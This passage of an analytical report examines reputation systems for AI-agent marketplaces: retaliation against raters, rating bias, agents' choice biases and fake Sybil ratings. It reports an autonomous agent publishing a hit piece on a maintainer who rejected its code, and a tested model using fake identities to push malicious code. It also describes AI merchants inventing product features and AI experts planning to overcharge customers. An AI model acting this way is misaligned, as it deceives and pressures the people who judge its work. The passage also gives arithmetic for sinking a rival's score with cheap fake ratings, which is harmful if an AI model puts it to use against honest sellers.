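| Buyers who paid at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality sent at first | 43% | 33% |
| Deals in which both sides rated each other badly | 14% | 47% |
| Non-paying buyers who ended with a good rating | 5% | 50% |

After the withdrawals, both kinds of market had almost the same overall mix of good and bad ratings. The totals therefore didn't show that half of the buyers who never paid now had a good rating for the unpaid deal.

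Buyers who had paid were harder to pressure. They mostly refused to withdraw a complaint unless the seller improved the goods, even if refusing left them with an undeserved bad rating. Buyers on eBay may have resisted in a similar way. Sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for a withdrawal more often than sellers who had left no rating (39% against 16%), but their requests succeeded less often.

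Withdrawal did little harm in the markets where only buyers rated. There, sellers improved their goods after 72% of bad ratings, compared with 4% when withdrawal was impossible. Buyers seem to have noticed, since they first rated 69% of deals badly, up from 29%, and then withdrew most of these ratings. This worked because the ratings were settled before the next round. In a live market, a purchasing agent that checked the score before the withdrawal would skip a seller whose customer had given a bad rating only to bargain.

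### Two cases of AI agents pressuring a reviewer

The closest thing to a documented case of an AI agent retaliating against an honest judge happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. As Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026*, the account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh, accusing him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had submitted it.

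Shambaugh investigated the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The person running the agent came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. They shared the agent's instructions, which included "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but also a rule against being an asshole. Activity logs on the blog show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted alone, 20% that its operator directed it and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media was more sceptical of such stories, and pointed out that humans were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

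The other case comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the institute's statement, which Pinsent Masons quotes, the model created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused.

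Constellation Research reports in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* that the institute urged caution because its own test design had encouraged the behaviour. The institute knew of no real-world harm from the attempt, but it had never seen a model deceive people outside a test so clearly without specific prompting.

These cases show that an agent can put pressure on someone who judges its work even when it cannot rate that person in return. eBay's ban would not have prevented either case. An angry freelancer could also write a blog post or open fake accounts, but an agent can do so within hours and at little expense.

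These two cases reveal very little about how common retaliation is. Nobody has counted how many rejections agents have accepted quietly, and Bolton and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of deals to measure retaliation on eBay. Neither case involved a reputation score, and Mythos 5 was trying to win approval rather than punish a refusal. Both maintainers held firm, so there is also no sign that reviewers became more lenient. But Shambaugh thought he was unusually well prepared, because he already understood such agents and had time to publish his side the same day, and he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

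### Public raters in agent registries

Agent registries have most of the features that made retaliation easy on eBay. ERC-8004 publishes a rating, along with the rater's address (a kind of public account number), as soon as the blockchain records it. A rated agent can watch for new ratings automatically and respond within minutes. If the rater also runs a registered agent, the rated agent can give that agent a bad rating, even without ever having been its customer. eBay began with similarly open rules in 1996, but by 2000 it accepted only ratings tied to a transaction.

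A single bad rating in return could cut an honest rater off from some suppliers. Suppose the agent that complained about the packaging firm's lost parcel has nine good ratings out of ten. A retaliatory rating lowers its score from 90% to 82%, and any supplier with an 85% threshold stops answering it. The packaging firm could also charge the agent more or ignore its orders, and no rule about ratings would prevent that.

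Because addresses are pseudonymous, a cautious rater could create a new one for every complaint. But buyers choose which raters to count, and they have little reason to count an address with no history. Honest raters must therefore choose between an established address, which gives their rating weight but exposes them to retaliation, and a new one, which is safe but easy to ignore.

Publishing only averages, as eBay did with its detailed ratings, would do little yet to protect raters from retaliation. Most rated agents still have only one rater, so the average exposes that rater. Requiring at least ten ratings before publishing an average would leave almost every agent without a score.

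No one seems to have measured retaliation in these registries. Agents rarely rate each other so far, which limits how often they can retaliate through ratings. It is also unclear whether the threat of retaliation would silence AI raters as it silenced people. An agent has no obvious reason to dread an angry email, but leaving a bad rating mostly helps other buyers and puts its principal's score at risk. An agent that looks after its principal's interests might therefore not leave one.

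Protecting raters can also make scores harder to contest. A seller who knows which order led to a complaint can respond with evidence, such as an apology from the courier. An eBay seller with a poor average for shipping speed could not tell which buyers were unhappy, so could not check whether they were right. Blind rating avoids some of this conflict because it hides the rating only for a while. A blockchain could support it by having raters post their ratings in encrypted form and reveal them later. But Bolton and colleagues warn that the delay lets a seller who has started cheating keep taking orders until the ratings appear. Once the ratings are revealed, the rater's address is public again, and the seller can still retaliate by refusing to serve the rater, charging them more or writing a blog post about them.

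## Bias in ratings and in agents' choices

A rater who means well and doesn't fear retaliation can still leave an unfair rating. Some customers judge the same work differently depending on who did it. Some rating forms cover things the seller doesn't control, such as the speed of a courier. Even when the record is fair, an agent using it to choose a supplier may be influenced by something unrelated to quality, such as which supplier answered first.

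### Race and gender in freelancers' ratings

Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, studied about 13,500 worker profiles that they collected from TaskRabbit and Fiverr in late 2015. TaskRabbit sells household jobs such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr sells online work such as logo design and translation. Workers did not state their race, so the researchers paid people to judge race and gender from the profile photos, roughly as a customer would. They then compared workers with similar experience and activity.

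TaskRabbit customers rated workers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers who looked Black averaged 0.97 and workers who looked White averaged 0.98, a small gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for experience, the odds of a higher score were about 26% lower for Black workers. A difference of 0.01 could matter for workers near the cutoff for TaskRabbit's "Elite" badge, which went to busy workers with 98% positive reviews. White women also had 10% fewer reviews than White men with similar records.

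The gaps were wider on Fiverr, where customers gave one to five stars. The odds of a higher rating were 36% lower for workers who looked Black than for those who looked White, and 20% lower for those who looked Asian. Women were rated slightly higher than men. Hiding one's appearance didn't help, since workers without a profile picture also had markedly lower ratings.

Hannák and colleagues had no independent measure of how well the workers did their jobs, so their data can't prove that customers were biased. They also couldn't tell whether any workers lost work because of the lower ratings.

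### Thumbs instead of stars

Better evidence comes from a home-services platform that switched from five stars to thumbs up or down without telling anyone in advance. Botelho and colleagues studied the switch using nearly 70,000 observations, published the study in *Nature*, and summarised it in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* (2025). Under the old system, customers gave non-White workers fewer five-star ratings than White workers. Seb Murray puts the difference at 3.5 percentage points in an article for Rice University's business school. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

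A difference of 3.5 points makes little difference to an average score. If all the missing fives were fours, the averages would differ by 0.035 stars, and if they were all ones, by 0.14. Few customers would notice either gap, but the difference in ratings came with a 9% difference in pay.

Botelho and colleagues think the five-star scale let customers express subtle prejudice. About 85% of ratings were fives, so a four hurt the worker even if the customer meant it as praise. A customer with a mild bias could give a non-White worker four stars for a good job without feeling unfair. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, the same customer has to decide whether the job was good or bad, and every good job gets the same rating.

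The thumbs scale could also have hidden a real difference in quality if non-White workers' good jobs were slightly worse than those of White workers. The researchers' follow-up experiments make this explanation less likely. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings on the five-star scale, and the thumbs scale weakened that link. Telling participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad also helped, even with five stars. A clear definition of a good rating may therefore matter more than the number of levels.

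Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings probably reduce this kind of bias, but they don't reliably remove it. TaskRabbit already used them when Hannák and colleagues found a ratings gap there. Botelho and colleagues studied the switch to thumbs on only one platform, and they looked only at male workers.

This remedy also seems to conflict with one for rating inflation. Garg and Johari's worded scales spread freelancers over six levels, which gives raters more chances to mark someone down slightly, but each level has a description, which leaves less room for interpretation. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Where a platform needs more detail, Botelho and colleagues suggest asking several well-defined yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time. On ERC-8004, which has no fixed scale, an aggregator could count only ratings that answer a specific question.

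### When a score reduces discrimination

Without scores, people guess about strangers, and those guesses can be much more biased than the scores. In *Detecting and Mitigating Discrimination in Online Platforms*, Luca and Svirsky (2020) recall an early hope that online markets would discriminate less because buyers and sellers deal at a distance and are fairly anonymous. Airbnb did not fulfill that hope, partly because hosts could see guests' names and photos before accepting them.

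Reviews can greatly reduce racial discrimination. Ruomeng Cui and colleagues sent booking requests from invented guests to 1,801 Airbnb hosts. When the guests had no reviews, hosts accepted those with African American-sounding names 19.2 percentage points less often than those with white-sounding names. When the guests had a positive review, the difference was not statistically detectable. Even a review that wasn't positive narrowed the gap, but a guest's own claim to be tidy and friendly did not. The hosts apparently used names to guess how guests would behave, and relied on them less when they had better information.

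Morgane Laouénan and Roland Rathelot found that Airbnb hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than other hosts for comparable homes in the same neighbourhood. They estimate that the whole difference would disappear if guests knew everything about the homes' quality.

The 19-point gap without reviews is far larger than the 3.5-point gap in five-star ratings on the home-services platform. The comparison is rough because these are different outcomes on different sites, but it suggests that a slightly biased score can be much fairer than no score. However, a guest needs a first review to benefit, and guests whom hosts keep turning away take longer to get one.

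A routing agent that sees only a score and a price cannot guess someone's race from a name or photo. Any racial bias in its choices would then have to come from the ratings, so it matters more that the ratings are fair.

### Blame for other people's failures

Many ratings describe how a customer felt about a whole transaction, but someone else then uses them to judge one party. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* gives the example of American restaurant managers who assess servers using surveys that ask diners whether they would recommend the restaurant. A server can therefore take the blame for a slow kitchen or high prices.

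An agent can lose points because of its principal's decisions. If a company tells its AI travel agent to book a flight for the same afternoon and then complains about the fare, the travel agent gets the bad rating.

Taking difficult work can also lower a party's score. Suppose one coding agent fixes 95% of easy bugs and 70% of hard ones, while a rival fixes 90% and 60%. If 80 of the first agent's 100 jobs are hard but only 20 of the rival's 100 are, the first agent succeeds 75 times and the rival 84. A buyer that requires an 80% success rate would exclude the better agent. Separate scores for easy and hard jobs would fix this. ERC-8004's optional tags could label jobs by difficulty if raters filled them in consistently.

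Tomašev and colleagues want agents to refuse improper requests, but refusing can hurt an agent's rating just as much, because a client who wanted the job done may rate it badly. Suppose an accounting agent receives 200 requests, four of which ask it to backdate an invoice. It refuses those four and does the rest well. If one in four satisfied clients leaves a good rating and all four refused clients leave a bad one, the agent has 49 good ratings out of 53, or 92%. A rival that backdates the invoices gets 50 good ratings out of 50.

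An aggregator could ignore ratings that follow a refusal. But then an agent could describe any failed job as a refusal on principle, so somebody would have to check what the client asked for.

### Small differences in the record

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also measures how strongly agents react to a seller's record. Three models shopped in a mock online store that randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, badges and position. The table shows how such changes affected a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

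| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A difference of 0.1 stars is about the size of the racial gap on the home-services platform, if some of the missing five-star ratings there became very low ones. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment on the furniture site Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales to human shoppers by only about 5%. The settings are too different for an exact comparison. But if agents hired workers the way they bought these products, workers could lose a lot of jobs because of a bias in ratings that few human customers would notice.

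The agents also favoured products with many reviews. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* estimates that if one of two otherwise identical products had ten times as many reviews, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it 2.6 times as often as the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.2 times and GPT-4.1 5.5 times. This preference is partly sensible, but it disadvantages newcomers and any group that gets fewer reviews for the same work.

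Agents often bought mostly a few products and never bought some of the others. A model update could change which products they favored, even though nothing in the store had changed. A seller could therefore lose most of its agent customers overnight without getting a bad rating.

Principals can change how much weight their agents give to ratings. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user cared little about other customers' opinions, the agents gave more weight to price. But agents told that their user cared about one thing mostly ignored everything else. If a buyer asks for "highly-rated products", the agent may reject good suppliers over a trivial difference in score.

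### Position on the page

A product's position on the page can affect agents' choices as much as its rating. In the mock store, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, though the favoured position varied between models.

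The 17 models that Cherep and colleagues tested did not all favour the same position. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose the product it saw first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to. When the two products had equal ratings and prices, 13 of the models showed a significant order effect, usually in favour of the second product, but GPT-5 and o3 did not. A buyer loses nothing if an agent breaks a tie this way, but a seller whose product always appears in the less favoured position could lose nearly every tie.

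The 2026 experiments are more reassuring overall, though they are not unanimous:

- In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), agents recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place preference of about 26 points.
- *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that a shopping agent picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when there was little else to separate the options.
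- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found low position bias in most models and a stronger bias in people.

Differences in how much computation the agents use may explain part of the disagreement. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and varied their reasoning effort, which is roughly how much computation a model uses before it acts. Position affected the final choice mainly at low effort, so even newer models may still show this bias if a company runs its purchasing agents on the cheapest setting.

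### The first offer usually wins

Agents seem to be much more biased when offers arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search a directory for restaurants or contractors, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some smaller open models.

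The first offer to arrive won 60–100% of the time, and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, but the first offer still won 60% of the time and the third 13%.

When the directory search listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. These models still preferred early offers, which a test that only shuffles a list would not have detected.

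Taking the first acceptable offer saves time, and the buyer loses little if later offers are no better. But it rewards speed over price and quality. If the packaging firm's owner answers messages personally, the firm will lose to a competitor whose agent replies within a second. The lost order produces no rating, so the owner has nothing in the firm's record to dispute.

The simulated market had no reputation system, so it is unclear whether a good score would persuade an agent to wait. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the models of late 2026. As a simple remedy, the marketplace could collect offers for a fixed period and then show them together in random order.

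### A preference for AI-written text

The wording of a seller's description also affects agents' choices. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues gave AI models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose between the items. The models tended to choose the one with the AI-written description. The researchers warned that AI agents might discriminate against humans in general.

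In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the later, published version of this experiment, which covered 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models each wrote descriptions and acted as judges. Averaged over all pairings, the judges preferred the AI-written version 78% of the time for products, 61% for abstracts and 63% for films. AI and human judges differed most on product descriptions written by GPT-4, which the AI judges chose 77–95% of the time and the human judges chose 36% of the time.

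The descriptions were of the same products, so the models' preference can't reflect better goods, though people may simply have worse taste in product descriptions. Żatuchin found no sign that models favoured their own writing over other models' writing, and the experiment would probably have detected a preference of five percentage points. Text from one model tends to appeal to the others, so a seller doesn't need to know which model a buyer uses.

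All five models are now old, and they saw only the descriptions. In the mock store, where agents could also see prices and ratings, having an AI model rewrite a product's description raised its market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, though the best one gained 23.6 points. This disadvantage is easier to escape than a biased rating, because the packaging firm's owner could have an AI model rewrite the firm's description in a minute, while replacing a biased rating requires new customers.

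## Fake ratings and replaceable identities

The unfair ratings described so far came from real customers. On an open registry, anyone can rate an agent without buying anything, so they can invent praise for their own agent or complaints about a competitor's. An agent with too many complaints can also register again under a new name. These tricks help dishonest sellers, and the defences against them can cause honest sellers to lose their records.

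### Ratings without customers

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on ERC-8004 from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May, 155,300 in total across Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- The ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile raters cannot move the score at will.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing.
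- Faking a score costs more than the faker can gain.

The registry met none of them. Mixed scales alone can make a good agent look terrible. On Ethereum, 19 ratings had the tag "review". Their median was 4, yet a quarter of them were 86 or higher, because some raters were marking out of 5 and others out of 100. A buyer who assumed every rating was out of 100 would mistake a good rating of 4 out of 5 for 4 out of 100.

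Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the rater had dealt with the agent, such as a proof of payment or a link to a task. Raters might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each rater on Base had sent anyone the type of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and found that only 6.2% had.

They then looked for Sybil identities, which are many accounts secretly run by one party.

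| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts wrote more than 28,000 ratings. Little money was at stake. Among the agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

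Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents in May. *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 by October, still far below ASPERN's count at the end of November. These counts may not cover the same blockchains. Nobody seems to have repeated the search for Sybil raters, so the shares in the table describe a much smaller registry than today's.

### Tracing the first coins

Posting a rating costs a small fee and a new blockchain account is empty, so somebody has to send the account its first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments backwards. If account A sent B its first coins, and B sent C its first coins, then B and C both belong to A's "funding tree". The method flags raters who share a tree, even if the tree spans two blockchains.

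Raters in the largest groups don't behave like real customers, which supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. A separate check on Base found 80 accounts that one operator had funded through a contract. Each account gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again.

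A shared funder is much weaker evidence by itself. An exchange may send coins to many unrelated customers from the same account. A company might fund accounts for twenty employees, or a platform might give every new customer a few coins. Xiong and colleagues leave out funders that are smart contracts because they consider these shared infrastructure, but they describe no such exclusion for exchanges. They also don't report how often the method flags innocent raters.

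Their own data suggest that this could be a real problem. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. Of the 770, 669 gave a code that leads to a transfer on the blockchain, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings did too. Some of these raters may have paid their own agents to make the praise look genuine, or copied the code from somebody else's payment. Others may have been real customers. Nearly all the payments went into one shared escrow account, which makes it hard to tell which agent got the money.

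The method also misses anyone careful enough to fund each fake account from a different source. It probably catches careless fakers and some honest customers.

### Pushing a rival down

A competitor can use fake accounts to get a good agent excluded. Suppose the agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and the attacker wants to bring the mean to a target *t*. One more rating, of value *v*, changes the mean to (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *v* gives

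*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If an agent has 50 ratings averaging 95, a single rating of −670 lowers its average to 80 (51 × 80 − 50 × 95 = −670). ERC-8004 would accept this rating, since it allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. A long record offers no protection, because the attacker can submit a larger negative rating. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

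A sensible aggregator would ignore anything outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then has to post several zeros. After *k* zeros the mean is *nm*/(*n* + *k*), which is below the target when

*k* > *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t*

If an agent has 50 ratings averaging 95, it takes at least three ratings of zero to bring its mean below a threshold of 90. Three lower it to 89.6 and cost about 0.8 cents in total on Base.

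Faking a rise takes far more ratings than faking a fall of the same size. An agent with 50 ratings averaging 85 would need 25 perfect scores to reach a threshold of 90, because a perfect score is only 10 points above the threshold, while a zero is 90 points below it. Rating inflation pushes thresholds towards the top of the scale, so sabotage takes fewer fake ratings. If the threshold were 50, lowering a score from 55 to 50 would take about as many fake ratings as raising one from 45 to 50.

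Most agents are even easier targets because they have only one rater. If an agent's only rating is 100, one rating of zero lowers its score to 50.

Using the median instead of the mean would help, though perhaps less than expected, because the attacker would need about 50 zeros against the agent with 50 ratings, which would cost around 14 cents. A buyer can also defeat the attack by choosing which raters to count, if it knows which ones to leave out. Xiong and colleagues note that the services meant to judge the raters do not exist yet.

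Scores can also fall because of honest mistakes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, model a marketplace in which a seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, recovers a little each round and falls in proportion to complaints. A completely honest seller ends up at

1 − *cp*/ρ

Here *p* is the share of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, *c* is the severity of the penalty and ρ is the speed of recovery. If 6% complain by mistake, *c* is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, an honest seller's score settles at 0.7, or 3.5 stars out of five. Yang and colleagues prevent this loss by forgiving complaints up to the normal rate of mistakes. This works for honest mistakes, but a rival can deliberately file more false complaints than the allowance covers.

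It is unclear whether rivals already do this on ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues took agents that had both suspect and other ratings and recalculated their scores without the suspect ones. On Ethereum, the suspect ratings had raised scores by a median of 11 points, so they mostly served as praise. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. This could be sabotage, but a more ordinary explanation is that automated raters gave nearly everyone a 70, which lowers the score of any agent with better ratings from other sources. The researchers report no confirmed attack on a rival, and they did not study whether any agent lost business because of fake ratings.

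### Cleaning up can erase a record

Deleting ratings from suspected Sybils would leave 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base (86.8%) with no ratings. The share would be 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 15.8% on Ethereum.

Many of these agents exist in name only and have no real reputation to lose. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had not linked a file describing what they do. But among the 4,495 with a valid file and a listed service, 78.5% would also lose every rating.

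Deleting a working agent's good ratings comes close to excluding it. Its score drops back to a newcomer's, which is below many buyers' thresholds, and the agent may never find out why. The aggregator's decision was about the raters, so it hasn't accused the agent of anything. To get the ratings back, the agent would have to show that its customers' accounts are independent of each other, which requires information about their finances that it doesn't have. Due process would need to cover the deletion of good ratings as well as the posting of bad ones.

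Fake praise for an agent is also poor evidence that the agent arranged it. Automated raters on Base seem to have rated agents in the registry almost indiscriminately. Of the rated agents there with no linked file, 98.5% had received suspect ratings. A buyer that treats such ratings as a sign of cheating would punish agents that never asked for them. A rival could also get a competitor penalized by posting fake praise that a filter would easily detect.

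### Newcomers pay for cheap names

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It works whenever buyers treat an unknown name better than one with a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problem in 2001. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) recounts their proof that when anyone can join freely under a new name, no stable arrangement does better than treating newcomers worse until they have earned some trust.

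Suppose an honest order earns a seller $10, while taking the money and sending nothing earns $60 but ruins the reputation of the name the seller is using. If buyers trust new names immediately, the seller can cheat on every order and re-register each time. If buyers instead require sellers to fill the first ten orders under any new name at cost, cheating still brings in an extra $50 today, but the seller gives up $100 of profit while building a new name, so honesty is more profitable. Requiring anything more than five orders at cost would be enough to make cheating unprofitable.

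These dues also fall on honest newcomers, because buyers cannot distinguish them from returning cheats. When identities are easy to replace, a market needs this distrust of newcomers to keep order. The routing agent's distrust cannot fairly be called a mistake, since a buyer that dropped it would attract whitewashers.

Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful score can withstand Sybil identities if it treats all accounts alike and looks only at the pattern of ratings. Roughly, an attacker can build a fake copy of the whole market and put its own agent in the best agent's position. A system that resists Sybils therefore has to start from some accounts trusted for other reasons. *AgentValve* starts from a set of trusted "roots", and a new agent that wants to sell services pays one of them a fee to get its first connection. Whoever picks the roots has a lot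 of power over who can enter the market.

### When burning a good name pays

Dues deter an agent only if it has more to gain from its reputation than from cheating. *Tempting the Agent* works out when this is true. Each period, an agent in this model can either earn an honest fee or steal part of the money customers have entrusted to it. After stealing, it starts again with almost no reputation.

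Under the paper's default settings, scaled up to dollars, even an agent with an excellent reputation can choose to cheat. Such an agent handles $1,000 per period and earns a 6% fee, or $60. It values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. If reputations change very slowly, its future fees are worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = $600. By cheating, it could take 70% of the $1,000, or $700. It would then pay $50 to re-enter the market under a new identity worth about $5. Cheating is therefore worth about $655, compared with $600 for staying honest.

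An agent with a weaker reputation that handles $400 per period has future fees worth $240 and could get only $235 by cheating, so it stays honest. A better reputation can therefore make an agent *more* likely to cheat, because customers trust it with more money. Without deposits, this happens in the slow-changing case when

θ > *f*/(1 − β)

where θ is the share an agent can steal, *f* is its fee and β is the value today of a dollar next period. In the example, 0.7 is greater than 0.6. If customers came more often and β were 0.95, the right side would be 1.2 and a good reputation would keep the agent honest.

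A deposit can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose the agent has to lock up 20% of the money it handles and loses this deposit if it cheats. The profit from cheating falls by $200, to about $455. Locking up $200 costs the agent perhaps $6 per period in lost returns, which reduces its future honest income to $540.

Deposits also burden honest agents, which have to raise the money. In the model, larger deposits lead these agents to spend less on quality, because each extra customer becomes less profitable. If locking up the deposit cost more than the fee, the deposit might even make cheating more attractive.

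The model also supports making a cheat start from nothing, since an agent that keeps part of its old standing has less to lose. But this assumes that only cheats are punished. If a marketplace confiscated deposits and wiped records whenever a score fell below 90, someone could trigger both penalties against an honest agent for less than a cent. Checking accusations before acting on them therefore matters more when penalties are harsher.

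### Is there anyone to punish?

Hu and colleagues think the whole approach is misguided because an AI agent lacks the stable identity that reputation depends on. An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and its operator can replace any of them while keeping the same name and ratings. The packaging firm could switch its sales agent to a cheaper, less reliable model and keep its score.

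Hu and colleagues argue that punishment has no lasting effect on an agent whose model does not change between interactions. The agent learns from a bad rating only if someone stores the rating in its memory, and the operator can wipe that memory. An operator can also replace a banned agent with an identical copy in seconds. Hu and colleagues compare the problem to court cases about people with dissociative identity disorder, in which judges have struggled to decide which personality is responsible for an act. They would replace reputation with real-time monitoring and limits set in advance.

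Ratings may describe software that no longer exists, which can hurt honest parties as well as protect dishonest ones. If an operator fixes a faulty agent, buyers may keep avoiding it because of the old version's ratings. Hu and colleagues suggest tying a reputation to an agent's exact configuration and resetting it after any change. This would clear the repaired agent's old ratings, but an operator could also erase deserved bad ratings by changing one word of the instructions. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a reset.

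Hu and colleagues' argument that punishment cannot work is less convincing. A bad rating can work without upsetting the agent if it costs the principal money, because the principal can then fix or replace the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that companies can have reputations because the people behind them bear the losses. The same is true of an agent that works for a packaging firm. They agree that operators can be held responsible for today's commercial services, but expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents and some run without any owner. Their objection is much stronger for these ownerless agents than for an agent whose bills somebody pays.

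An experiment by Yang and colleagues also suggests that agents can respond to penalties without feeling them. AI merchants wrote product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, they invented product features at rates of 63–80%, even when told to be honest. The researchers then cut a merchant's reputation score and sales after complaints. Each time the score fell, they also sent the merchant a short note to watch its reputation and reconsider what might have hurt it. Merchants lied much less then than when lying went unpenalized.

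The note seems to have been essential, because stating the reputation rule in the merchant's instructions did not produce the same self-correction. This partly supports Hu and colleagues, since a falling score on its own may not change an agent's behaviour. But a reminder is easy to add, and an operator who is losing sales has good reason to add one.

### AI customers who kept hiring cheats

Reputation also depends on customers who stop buying from cheats. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested whether AI customers do this. In each simulated market, four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds, and GPT-5.1 played every part. As in car repair, a customer has a big or a small problem but doesn't know which. The expert can charge for the expensive repair but do the cheap one, which fixes only small problems.

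Experts instructed to maximise their own income planned to cheat in this way almost every time. In some markets the customers could recognise each expert from earlier rounds, and in others the experts were anonymous. The four customers together earned an average of $55 when they could recognise experts and $160 when they could not, even though recognition should help customers avoid cheats. They would have earned $102 by hiring nobody. Once prices were low enough, the customers kept coming back and losing money.

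The result reversed when the experts weren't told what to aim for. Customers then earned $184 with recognisable experts and $103 with anonymous ones, partly because recognisable experts cheated slightly less. So reputation sometimes helped customers, but not reliably. Telling the experts to value fairness, or the customer's income as well as their own, reduced cheating far more than reputation did.

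This experiment provides little direct evidence about registries, because each customer knew only its own history and there was no public score. The shopping agents described earlier responded strongly to a difference of 0.1 stars. The models and tasks differ, but AI buyers may react more to a displayed rating than to their own experience of being cheated. If so, an honest seller with a false bad score could lose more business than a cheat with no ratings.

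### Who can start again

A new name would help even an honest seller with a bad score. After its lost parcel, the packaging firm would need seven good orders in a row to reach a Beta score of 85%, while a newly registered supplier would need five. Under the simple mean, the firm would need three and the newcomer one. With either score, the firm would reach 85% sooner by registering under a new name, even though it would lose its nine good ratings along with its two bad ones.

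An anonymous operator using software can switch to a new identity within hours. This is much harder for the packaging firm, because its name is on its contracts, bank account and van. Drivers and freelancers who had to show a passport to join a platform can't do it without breaking the rules, and neither can customers whose accounts are tied to a verified identity.

Lasting exclusion therefore falls hardest on people and firms that cannot change their identities, and many of these are easy to identify because they have nothing to hide. A cheat who expects to be caught can keep spare identities ready. Stricter identity checks would make whitewashing harder, but they would also make it harder for honest parties to escape false ratings.

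## How one bad mark becomes lasting exclusion

An honest seller that keeps its name can recover from an undeserved low rating only by earning better ones, which requires customers. If buyers avoid the seller because of the rating, they never discover that it was wrong. An undeserved high rating tends to correct itself, because it attracts buyers, who soon find out what the seller is really like.

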